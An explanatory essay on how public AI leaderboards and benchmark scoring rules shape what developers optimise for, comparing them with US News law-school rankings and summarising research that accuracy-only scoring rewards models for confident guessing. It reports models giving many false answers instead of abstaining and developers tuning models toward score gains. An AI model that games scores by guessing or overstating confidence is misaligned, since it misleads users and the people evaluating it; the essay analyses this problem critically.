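# How public leaderboards reshape what AI developers optimise for

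## What AI leaderboards are and why developers care about rank

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on tests or by people's votes. The best-known ones rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Buyers consult these tables when they choose a model, and developers quote them when they launch one. Developers therefore have a reason to build models that rank well, which may not be the same as building honest and reliable ones. Whether the rankings have changed what developers build depends a good deal on how the rankings work.

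### From a benchmark to an index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A tester gives every model the same tasks under the same settings, marks the output by the rule and averages the marks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how one prominent testing company does this. Under its usual rule, pass@1, a model gets credit for a task only if its first attempt is right. When the company runs a test several times, it averages over all the runs, so a model that tries 40 problems five times each and gets 90 of the 200 attempts right scores 45%.

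The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks. In one of the company's tests, models carry out office workflows across several business applications. A model that breaks a guardrail by disturbing something it had to leave alone gets zero for that task, however much of the rest it finished. A more forgiving rule would score the same behaviour differently and might change the models' ranking.

To rank models overall, somebody also has to decide how much each benchmark counts. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, each category worth a quarter. In version 5.0.1 the weights are these:

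| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows across business applications | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
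| Coding | Terminal-Bench | Completes tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks at the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Solves problems with numbers, formulas or code | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers 3,000 questions, with separate credit for avoiding wrong answers | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

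The weights determine how much a gain on each benchmark raises a model's index. Ten more percentage points on HLE-Diamond add one point, while ten more on GDP.pdf add half a point. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase largely by comparing models' work in pairs, which produces a rating instead of a percentage. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a gain of 100 rating points, once weighted, adds 0.75 of a point to the index. Other weights would be just as defensible, and a law firm and a software company would probably choose different ones. Artificial Analysis concedes that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", though it also considers the index more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. Developers who want to raise their rank gain most by working on benchmarks that have high weights and on which scores are easy to improve.

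### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Many of the things people ask chatbots to do, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer. The website Arena deals with this problem by asking the public to judge the answers. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter did not yet know the names.

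A simple tally of wins would favour models that met weaker opponents. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, describes correcting for this with a statistical method that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a rating, and the difference between two models' ratings determines the probability that a voter will prefer one to the other. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes as likely as possible. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never met can still be compared through the opponents they share. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

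The result is the Arena rating. For models A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins a vote is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Elo formula from chess, which the research group LMSYS adopted when it launched *Chatbot Arena* in 2023. If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the votes. In December 2023, LMSYS listed OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 at 1118. That 99-point lead implies that voters would still choose Claude 2.1 more than a third of the time. An expected win rate of 91% requires a 400-point lead, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide.

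Only the differences between Arena ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 to every rating would not change any prediction. Arena scales the ratings to fall in the familiar range of chess ratings, and it describes this scaling as purely cosmetic.

At first the site also followed chess in updating ratings after each contest, which gave recent results more weight. This suits chess players, who can improve with practice, but a released model mostly stays the same. Because of this, and because the site has the complete record of votes, LMSYS switched in December 2023 to fitting all the votes at once, which gave steadier ratings and better estimates of their error. LMSYS noted a weakness in this method, since a company can change a model it hosts itself without telling anyone.

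Ratings near the top of the table are close together. *Arena-Rank*, the company's published ranking code, comes with a sample leaderboard of ten models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 is fourth, with a rating of 1079, and the ninth model is 12 points behind. By the formula, o3 would win about 52% of votes between the two, so a developer who could win over two more voters in every hundred might climb five places. Some of the order is also noise. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst places the margins of error allow. In the sample, Arena's rule puts o3 anywhere from second to ninth. An announcement that a model "ranks fourth" omits both the small gaps in rating and the uncertainty in rank.

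Arena's rating measures which answer people prefer, not whether the answer is correct (The Next Web, 2026). Nobody at Arena checks whether the winning answer is true, and voters who ask a question in earnest often don't know. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but votes can match expert judgments on average even if voters miss errors that sound plausible.

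### Where a developer can respond to a score

A developer can respond to a benchmark result at several stages, the earliest of which is choosing training data. A company whose model does badly on scientific programming can collect more scientific code, which should make the model better at scientific programming in general. It can also collect material that closely resembles the benchmark's questions, which may help with little else. Sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers call this contamination, and Chiang and colleagues gave it as one reason for preferring fresh prompts from users to a fixed test.

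Post-training is the tuning that follows a model's initial training. It affects how long, warm and confident the model's answers are, and when it admits that it does not know. Much of this tuning relies on people or other models judging sample answers, so a developer can make the tuning closely match what a leaderboard rewards.

Development also produces many versions of a model, and someone has to pick the one to release. Arena lets companies try unreleased versions on its voters under codenames, and it has described these trials as a way for companies to learn what to release publicly. The version that earns the rank need not be the one that customers get. In April 2025 Arena complained that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. (That entry is the ninth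 model in the sample leaderboard above.)

Finally, a developer decides which results to publish. A launch announcement has room for a dozen numbers at most, and the company chooses which benchmarks, settings and rival models to include. This decision affects what outsiders know about the model but not the model itself, so a leaderboard could badly distort the public record without changing the products much.

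### What a rank is worth

Developers act as if rank matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The Next Web's January article reported that labs also consult the rankings before releases and product decisions.

Arena's growth gives a rough idea of the money involved. Its first leaderboard, in May 2023, covered nine models and 4,700 votes, and LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, ranked first. The project became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". Customers get analyses of how voters judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. By December the service's annualised revenue was 30 million dollars. On 29 June 2026 Arena announced that this had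 reached 100 million, with more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes to date. In October investors put in another 200 million dollars at a valuation of 3.1 billion, up from 1.7 billion in January, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The revenue figure is a recent pace projected over a full year. The Next Web points out that customers pay for what they use, with no subscription to guarantee next year's income. Arena therefore earns more when labs test and release more models, according to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies.

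Some of the companies that Arena ranks are also its customers. Arena has promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and having paying customers is not evidence that it has broken this promise. In January 2026, Arena explained the demand by saying that enterprises need to know which models perform best for them, while AI labs need "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that it competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that help developers refine models during post-training. If this is right, labs are paying for voters' judgments at least partly to build models that voters like better.

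These sums show that developers and their customers take this kind of measurement seriously, but they don't show how many sales a company loses when it drops from first to third. A lab might buy Arena's data and care little about its public rank, and the revenue also includes what enterprises spend on choosing among models built by others.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the standard warning about such measures: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once governments used them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording. A benchmark of history questions may measure a model's knowledge of history quite well, as long as nobody trains for it. Once developers do, a score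 can rise because a model knows more history or because it has become good at questions of that format, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. The law doesn't predict how much less accurate a measure will become. Effort to raise a score often improves the underlying ability as well, and a benchmark under heavy pressure can remain informative for years.

Optimising for leaderboard votes can make a model less honest even when its developers mean well. A team might study its vote data, notice that people prefer answers without hedges, and train its next model to hedge less. If the hedges were warranted, the new model is less honest, even though the team has broken no rule and may sincerely believe it is serving its users.

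But the same team might have done the same thing without a leaderboard, because its own customers also dislike hedging. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) illustrates this difficulty with a mathematical model in which developers invest to beat their rivals in head-to-head comparisons. The competition shapes which capabilities they invest in, even though the model does not assume that any of them aims at a particular public ranking. Finding that AI models have drifted towards what leaderboards reward therefore does not show that leaderboards caused the drift, since the market might have had the same effect. It would help to have a scoring rule that changed on a known date, if models then changed in the direction of the new rule and did not change as much elsewhere. A gap between scores on published questions and scores on new ones of equal difficulty would also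 help, as would a record of the versions that a developer tested and discarded.

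## What field studies of ranked law schools found

The magazine US News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. According to Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), reputation surveys make up 40% of a school's score, selectivity 25%, graduates' success in finding jobs 20%, and resources 15%. Between 1993 and 2003 the magazine numbered the top 50 schools and sorted the other 130 or so into three lower tiers. No other publication had comparable influence in legal education, and US News ranked every accredited school, including those that objected.

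*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the best-known account of how rankings affected law schools. Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Espeland and Sauder studied it mainly through interviews, including 135 in-depth interviews with deans, associate deans, heads of admissions and careers offices, and professors at more than 50 law schools.

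Interviews can show how a ranking affects a decision, which is hard to see in statistics, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Most law school administrators disliked the ranking, and in 2003 the deans of 178 of the 186 accredited schools signed a letter to applicants criticising it. People who resent a ranking may blame it for choices they would have made anyway.

### Two ways a ranking changes what it measures

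Suppose a school's score slips a little by chance, moving it from the second tier to the third. Some applicants with the best test scores go elsewhere because of the lower tier. The next entering class then has a lower median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which US News counts as part of selectivity. The school is now weaker by the magazine's own measure, so its lower rank has become accurate. Espeland and Sauder call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that comes true because people act on it. An administrator whose school had dropped the same way gave them almost exactly this account. Students asked why they should enrol at a third-tier school, employers asked why they should hire from one, and the school ended up with "less-good students".

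The reputation surveys could also lead to the same result. Few people know much about 180 law schools, so last year's rank could easily influence this year's opinions. The evidence for this is weaker. Sauder and Lancaster cite a 2001 study by Schmalbeck, who found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the following year's survey.

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into one number on a common scale. US News starts with things that have no common unit, such as lawyers' opinions, test scores, jobs and library books. It weights them, adds them up and scales the totals so that the top school scores 100. If Yale came top with 22 points and the University of Alabama had 10.4, Alabama would score 47.3. In the ranking, a school that trains public defenders for its own city and a school that trains future professors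 differ only in their scores.

People then start to think in terms of the number. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), which Sauder and Espeland wrote for general readers in *Contexts*, quotes a second-year law student who said that a prestigious school helps a lawyer throughout a career. Asked what "prestigious" meant, the student named the magazine that publishes the rankings and added, "It's the only way to go."

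Rankings also do some good. One dean told the researchers that deans used to be able to go on about how great their programmes were, and that numbers made it harder to fool people. The dean, who admitted to being an outlier among deans, compared the ranking to consumer reports on cars.

Deans who wanted a higher rank had reason to care about LSAT scores far more than their official weight suggested. Klein and Hamilton calculated in 1998 that the median LSAT score of the entering class could by itself explain 90% of the differences in rank, even though the LSAT was only one part of selectivity, which was only a quarter of the US News formula. It could explain so much because schools' median scores differed a lot and correlated with much else that US News counted.

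### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder group the schools' responses by whether they changed spending, changed people's jobs or merely changed the numbers.

Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures, which they mailed to people at other schools who might fill in the reputation survey. Administrators told the researchers that scholarships or new programmes would have been a better use of the money, but most did not dare to stop. They also admitted that they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. Schools also gave more scholarship money to applicants with high test scores and less to applicants who needed it, which, unlike the brochures, changed who enrolled.

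The rankings redefined work most clearly in careers offices. US News counted how many graduates had jobs, so careers staff spent more time tracking down every graduate to find out whether they were employed. That left less time for counselling students and contacting employers, which had been central to the job. Some staff described a conflict of interest, because a student might do better to turn down a first offer and wait, but the school's figures would look better if the student accepted it before the reporting date. Staff who failed to improve the figures risked losing their jobs.

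Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. In 2002 Whitman, then acting president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several methods. Some schools encouraged applications from people with no chance of admission, because rejecting them made the school look more selective. Some admitted a smaller first-year class and filled the empty seats with good transfer students. Others gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs and counted them as employed. Sauder and Espeland add that some schools moved students with low test scores into part-time or evening programmes, which kept those scores out of the selectivity figures. Others encouraged professors to take leave in the spring, because the magazine calculated student-faculty ratios from autumn figures. One college offered new graduates a five-dollar sandwich voucher in return for a one-dollar donation,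 to raise the percentage of alumni who gave.

Nobody knows how common these tricks were, because schools that game a ranking have good reason to keep quiet about it. Administrators gossiped about the tricks, and reporters occasionally exposed one. The interviews do show that people across the profession knew the methods, and that the methods closely followed the details of the ranking formula.

### Why the schools could not ignore the ranking

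Organisations often comply with unwelcome outside demands on paper but carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. A university might write a strategic plan to satisfy a funder and then ignore it. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why law schools had failed to do the same with the US News rankings.

Outside pressure was part of the reason. One dean described professors and administrators who dismissed the ranking as "a bunch of hooey" until their school fell. Then the trustees asked why they should give the school more money, and alumni doubted whether they should support a school going in the wrong direction. The rank is published, so a careers office can't keep it from alumni the way it can hide a good deal from an inspector who visits occasionally.

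Sauder and Espeland thought that this was only part of the explanation, because people inside the schools had also come to judge themselves by the ranking. They drew on the philosopher Michel Foucault's argument that people under constant observation learn to police their own behaviour. Administrators worried about the next edition months ahead, and some enjoyed working out how to raise their school's rank. Even opponents were drawn in, since a dean who wanted to attack the formula had to master it first. *Worlds of Rankings* (Ringel, Espeland, Sauder and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that academics who criticise a ranking's methods tend to accept that some better ranking would be legitimate. Yale and several other leading law schools did not stop cooperating with US News until late 2022.

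Rankings also make it harder to relax than ratings do. Every country can in principle hold a AAA credit rating, but only one school can be ninth unless there is a tie. Ringel and colleagues describe a university research manager who announced that the university had won more outside funding than the year before, then called this a serious problem because several rivals had increased theirs by more.

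### What a change in rank did to admissions

All this fear would have been misplaced if applicants ignored small changes in rank. Sauder and Lancaster tested whether they did, using figures for American law schools from 1996 to 2003. Their method compared each school with itself in other years. Yale attracts more good applicants than most schools for many reasons besides its rank, but as long as those reasons stay the same from year to year, they cannot explain why applications rise when rank does. The calculation also allowed for the size of each school and for national swings in applications. Within the top 50, Sauder and Lancaster found these effects:

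| Outcome | One place higher | Ten places higher |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 19 more | About 190 more |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or above | Up 0.13 percentage points | Up 1.3 points |
| Share of applicants the school accepts | Down 0.2 points | Down 2 points |
| Share of accepted applicants who enrol | Up 0.18 points | Up 1.8 points |

A change of one place had little effect, but schools could move many places at once. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd in the 1996 ranking to 43rd in 1997, and applications the following year dropped from 1,915 to 1,536. That loss of 379 is almost exactly what the table implies for a fall of 20 places, but the close match is partly luck. Applications to top-tier schools were falling by about 9% on average, so Wisconsin would probably have lost about 170 anyway. The number of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 also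 fell by 170, presumably in part because of the same national decline.

Schools in the top tier received 177 more applications than schools in the fourth, but Sauder and Lancaster found no significant differences in applications among the second, third and fourth tiers. They also thought that highly ranked schools might charge more and low-ranked ones less, but tuition hardly changed with rank.

Sauder and Lancaster also looked for the vicious circle that the administrators feared. A school whose share of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 rose by one percentage point later climbed about half a place. They conclude that a change in rank can lead to a further change in the same direction, but their own estimates imply that this effect is weak. If a school rises ten places, its share of high-scoring applicants grows by 1.3 points, which is worth about two-thirds of a place in a later ranking.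 Rank was very persistent from year to year, so a school that fell tended to stay down, but it did not keep falling.

The study's main weakness is that a real improvement at a school, such as good hiring, could have raised both its rank and its applications. Sauder and Lancaster reasonably reply that about 68% of the top 50 schools changed places each year, mostly because of tiny differences in score between similar schools. Legal education cannot have improved and worsened that often, so applicants were probably responding at least partly to noise.

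### Why organisations in one field grow alike

A ranking gives every school the same target, so one might expect schools to become more similar. Sociologists had a theory of this before US News began ranking law schools. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue that once organisations form a recognisable field, each organisation's sensible attempts to change make all of them more alike. They call this institutional isomorphism and describe three routes to it.

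Under coercive pressure, an organisation conforms because it depends on someone who demands it. DiMaggio and Powell argue that organisations conform more when they are more dependent and when fewer parties control the resources they need. AI developers could face this pressure from a large customer that refuses to consider any model below a certain benchmark score, or from an investor who will fund the next round only if the developer places in a leaderboard's top five.

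The mimetic route is imitation, which is more likely when goals are vague and nobody is sure what works. AI development fits this description well. Developers can see from a leaderboard such as Arena which rival's model ranks first, and so whom to copy, but they may not know why it ranks first. They can copy what is visible, such as longer answers or a friendlier tone, in the hope that one of these was the cause.

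Normative isomorphism comes from the professions. People who train in the same places and read the same journals bring the same idea of good work to whichever organisation employs them. Many AI researchers learned in graduate school that a new method deserves attention if it beats the best published score. They would probably keep chasing benchmark scores even at a company whose managers didn't care about leaderboards.

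Later research on many kinds of organisation strongly supports the idea that they grow alike by imitating one another, while the evidence for coercion and professional norms as causes is mixed. AI models could therefore grow more alike even without leaderboards, because developers would still imitate one another's successful products and researchers would still take their habits with them when they changed companies.

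### What carries over to AI developers

Law schools had one ranking to worry about, while AI developers have dozens, so each should have less influence. Business schools, which several publications rank, have kept more autonomy than law schools, and Contexts attributes this partly to their freedom to build a reputation on whichever ranking suits them. By the same logic, AI developers would probably advertise the leaderboards on which they do well and say little about the rest. But having many leaderboards gives developers more autonomy only if the leaderboards reward different things. If most of them give no credit for either a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know", a developer has the same reason to discourage "I don't know" whichever leaderboard it chooses.

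AI developers get feedback far faster than law schools do. A law school that changed its scholarships had to wait for a new class to arrive and then for the next ranking. Sauder and Lancaster had to allow two years between a ranking and the published data on the applicants who had used it. An AI developer can run a fixed benchmark on a new version of a model within days and discard the version if it does badly. So when a prominent leaderboard changes its scoring, models should start to move in the rewarded direction within months. If several generations of models show no such movement, either developers don't care much about that leaderboard or the behaviour is hard to change.

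Developers can also train directly on the kind of task in the benchmark. Law schools had no close equivalent, because they could recruit students with high LSAT scores but could not raise those scores through teaching. Gaming should therefore be at least as common among developers as it was among law schools. Developers may do it without intending to deceive, because they may not know whether training has produced real ability. Where gaming occurs, models should score lower on new questions of the same difficulty than on the benchmark.

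The self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school's rank affects its later rank, is the law school finding that applies least well to AI leaderboards. US News based 40% of its score on reputation, and its later scores also reflected the students whom a high rank had attracted. A model's score on a fixed set of questions does not rise because the model is famous, and blind voting keeps Arena's voters from simply deferring to last month's rankings. A high rank may still bring in customers and investors, whose money pays for the computing power to train a better model. But that effect is less direct, and the model still has to be better to score higher, so lucky gains in rank should mostly fade.

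Sauder and Espeland's claim that people come to judge themselves by a ranking is harder to test from outside. If it applies to AI, we would expect developers to consult leaderboards when deciding what to train and release, even when they think the leaderboards are flawed. A company's public criticism of a leaderboard would then be poor evidence that the company ignores it.

The most important finding for honesty is that law schools cut aid to students who needed it while spending more on scholarships for students with high test scores, which the ranking counted. This didn't require anyone to decide that poor students didn't matter. An AI developer could neglect a model's willingness to admit ignorance in the same way, through many small decisions to favour whatever raises the score. Those decisions would make models less honest where scoring rewards confident guesses and more honest where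 it penalises them.

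## How scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most popular AI benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. An unanswered question counts as wrong, so a model that abstains, by declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know, scores no better than one that makes something up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) argues that this encourages hallucinations, which are confident, plausible statements that are false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, preprint, September 2025) had made much the same case.

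### Where false answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it to produce text that resembles what it has read, and a false date of birth looks just like a true one. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

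Their proof compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can do the sorting after a fashion, because it assigns each statement a probability, and one can treat everything above a certain probability as true. A pretrained model that rarely wrote falsehoods would therefore also sort well. Apart from some correction terms, which are usually small,

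$$\text{error rate in writing} \geq 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones, and it rarely misspells words. Birthdays follow no pattern, so when the training text never mentions them, sorting correct dates from incorrect ones is little better than tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. A model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts them, which for these birthdays is close to 100%. A related theorem covers facts that the text mentions only once, perhaps in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the text mentions them often.

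Developers can use post-training to teach a pretrained model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise abstained would never hallucinate. They think models still guess after post-training largely because of how benchmarks score them.

### Why guessing is the best strategy

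Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best candidate answer is right. If the model gives that answer, it earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

A model that abstains earns 0, while one that answers earns $p$ on average, where $p$ is the probability that its most likely answer is correct. Answering is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero. If the question has a right answer among a finite number of plausible ones, $p$ can't be zero, because the probabilities of those answers add up to at least one. The model with the highest expected score therefore never abstains.

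The proof is trivial, as Kalai and colleagues say, but it applies very widely because it doesn't depend on how the model works or how much it knows. Even a model that can search the web does better to guess when the search finds nothing.

The reward for guessing varies a good deal between benchmarks. A model that guesses at random on a thousand birthdays it doesn't know will get about three right, which barely raises its score. If it guesses at random on a thousand multiple-choice questions with four options, it will get about 250 right, which could easily decide a close ranking.

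### What an error penalty changes

An error penalty takes points away for a wrong answer. If the penalty is $L$ points, and an abstention still scores 0, the expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

This is above zero when $p(1+L) > L$, so the model should answer only if

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, the threshold $t$ is one half. A model that is 60% likely to be right should answer, because it expects to gain 0.6 and lose 0.4. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is three quarters, and the same model should abstain, because it would still gain 0.6 on average but lose 1.2. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and a penalty of 0 gives ordinary accuracy. (The preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.)

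A benchmark can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Examiners have long penalised wrong answers, for example in India's engineering and medical entrance exams and in earlier versions of the American SAT. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar penalty for SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions that grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to Kalai and colleagues, people often quote plain accuracy on SimpleQA anyway.

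Large penalties for wrong answers magnify mistakes in the benchmark itself. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had a faulty reference answer or more than one defensible answer. If a perfect model answered every question and was marked wrong on those 3%, its accuracy would be 97%. Its score would be 88 with a penalty of 3, and 70 with a penalty of 9.

It is also unclear how large the penalty should be. Misreading an obscure acronym does little harm, while overstating how much weight a lift can carry could kill someone. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, discusses a "net score" that Anthropic used in 2026. It gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, however much harm a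 wrong answer could do.

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question includes the scoring for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A question might state that mistakes lose three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. If the benchmark measures ordinary accuracy, the instruction would be to make a best guess. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best under every penalty, by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below the stated threshold, whereas with a hidden penalty a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others. The benchmark's operator can then test several penalties instead of having to find the one correct penalty.

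### Two OpenAI models, rescored

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from the formulas above.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
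| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is slightly ahead on accuracy but far behind with either penalty. Any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would reverse the order, because o4-mini has only two more right answers per hundred questions and 49 more wrong ones.

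With a penalty of 1, both models score below zero, so a model that answered nothing would beat them. This is partly because SimpleQA is unusually hard. Its question writers kept a question only if OpenAI's models had answered it wrongly in at least one of four attempts. But an operator who chose a large penalty for a hard benchmark could end up with a useless model at the top of the leaderboard.

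The same reversal appears in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), one part of which uses 2,104 questions to test whether models can recall facts without searching the web. GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 67.6%, while o4-mini got 20.4% right and abstained on 10.5%. o4-mini therefore gave roughly four times as many wrong answers, yet it scores higher on accuracy, the main measure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* acknowledges that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, and also reports accuracy on attempted questions only. That measure has the opposite weakness, since a model could score 100% by answering one question correctly and abstaining on the rest.

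To test whether the newer model, GPT-5-mini, knows less than o4-mini, Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to make a best guess. Their figures without the instruction differ somewhat from OpenAI's earlier ones.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, no instruction | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Right, told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
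| Wrong, told to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |

Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test was due to its caution. That caution also seems to have been mostly justified. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions, but fewer than one in ten of those extra answers were right, so its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points.

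### How many benchmarks give credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to software pass a set of tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of fields. On SWE-bench, a model that submits a broken fix scores the same as one that reports that it could not find the bug.

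The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. A response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" would probably get that score. A "fair" response that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Even the benchmark that gives some credit for abstaining may therefore give more for a hallucination.

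Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their prominence. Their survey also predates Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. But their selection overlapped heavily with the benchmarks developers were reporting at the time. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Researchers have built many benchmarks to measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a leaderboard averages nine accuracy benchmarks and one that deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. A developer trains its model to abstain on the 20% of questions in each benchmark where it would be right only a quarter of the time. The model loses 5 points on each accuracy benchmark, or 45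 in all. On the tenth benchmark, it gains 10 points if a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer earns, and 40 if it loses three times as much. The model's average falls in either case, although it now gives far fewer false answers.

Kalai and colleagues contrast guessing with models' habit of starting answers with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other benchmarks, whereas abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them. They therefore want operators to change how they score the benchmarks that developers already care about.

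### Testing a remedy under different scoring rules

If accuracy scoring discourages honesty, a technique that reduces hallucinations should look bad under it. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with four leading models and all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the technique they used, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. The idea is that a model making up a date will often make up a different one the second time.

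The table shows each model's results without the technique and then with it. The first two columns of results come from the ordinary test, in which the questions did not mention scoring. The last two come from open rubrics and give points per hundred questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
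| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

(The shares of wrong answers follow from the published accuracy and penalised scores, and rounding may put them off by a point.)

In the ordinary test, the technique cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy by 7 percentage points. Most people who use a chatbot to look up facts would probably accept that trade. A developer that judged the technique by accuracy would reject it for all four models. With open rubrics, the technique raised every model's score, with or without a penalty.

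The gain of one or two points without a penalty is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from choosing between answers, not from abstaining. The instructions for that test ruled out abstaining, so Kalai and colleagues sensibly changed the technique and had the model pick the better of its two answers.

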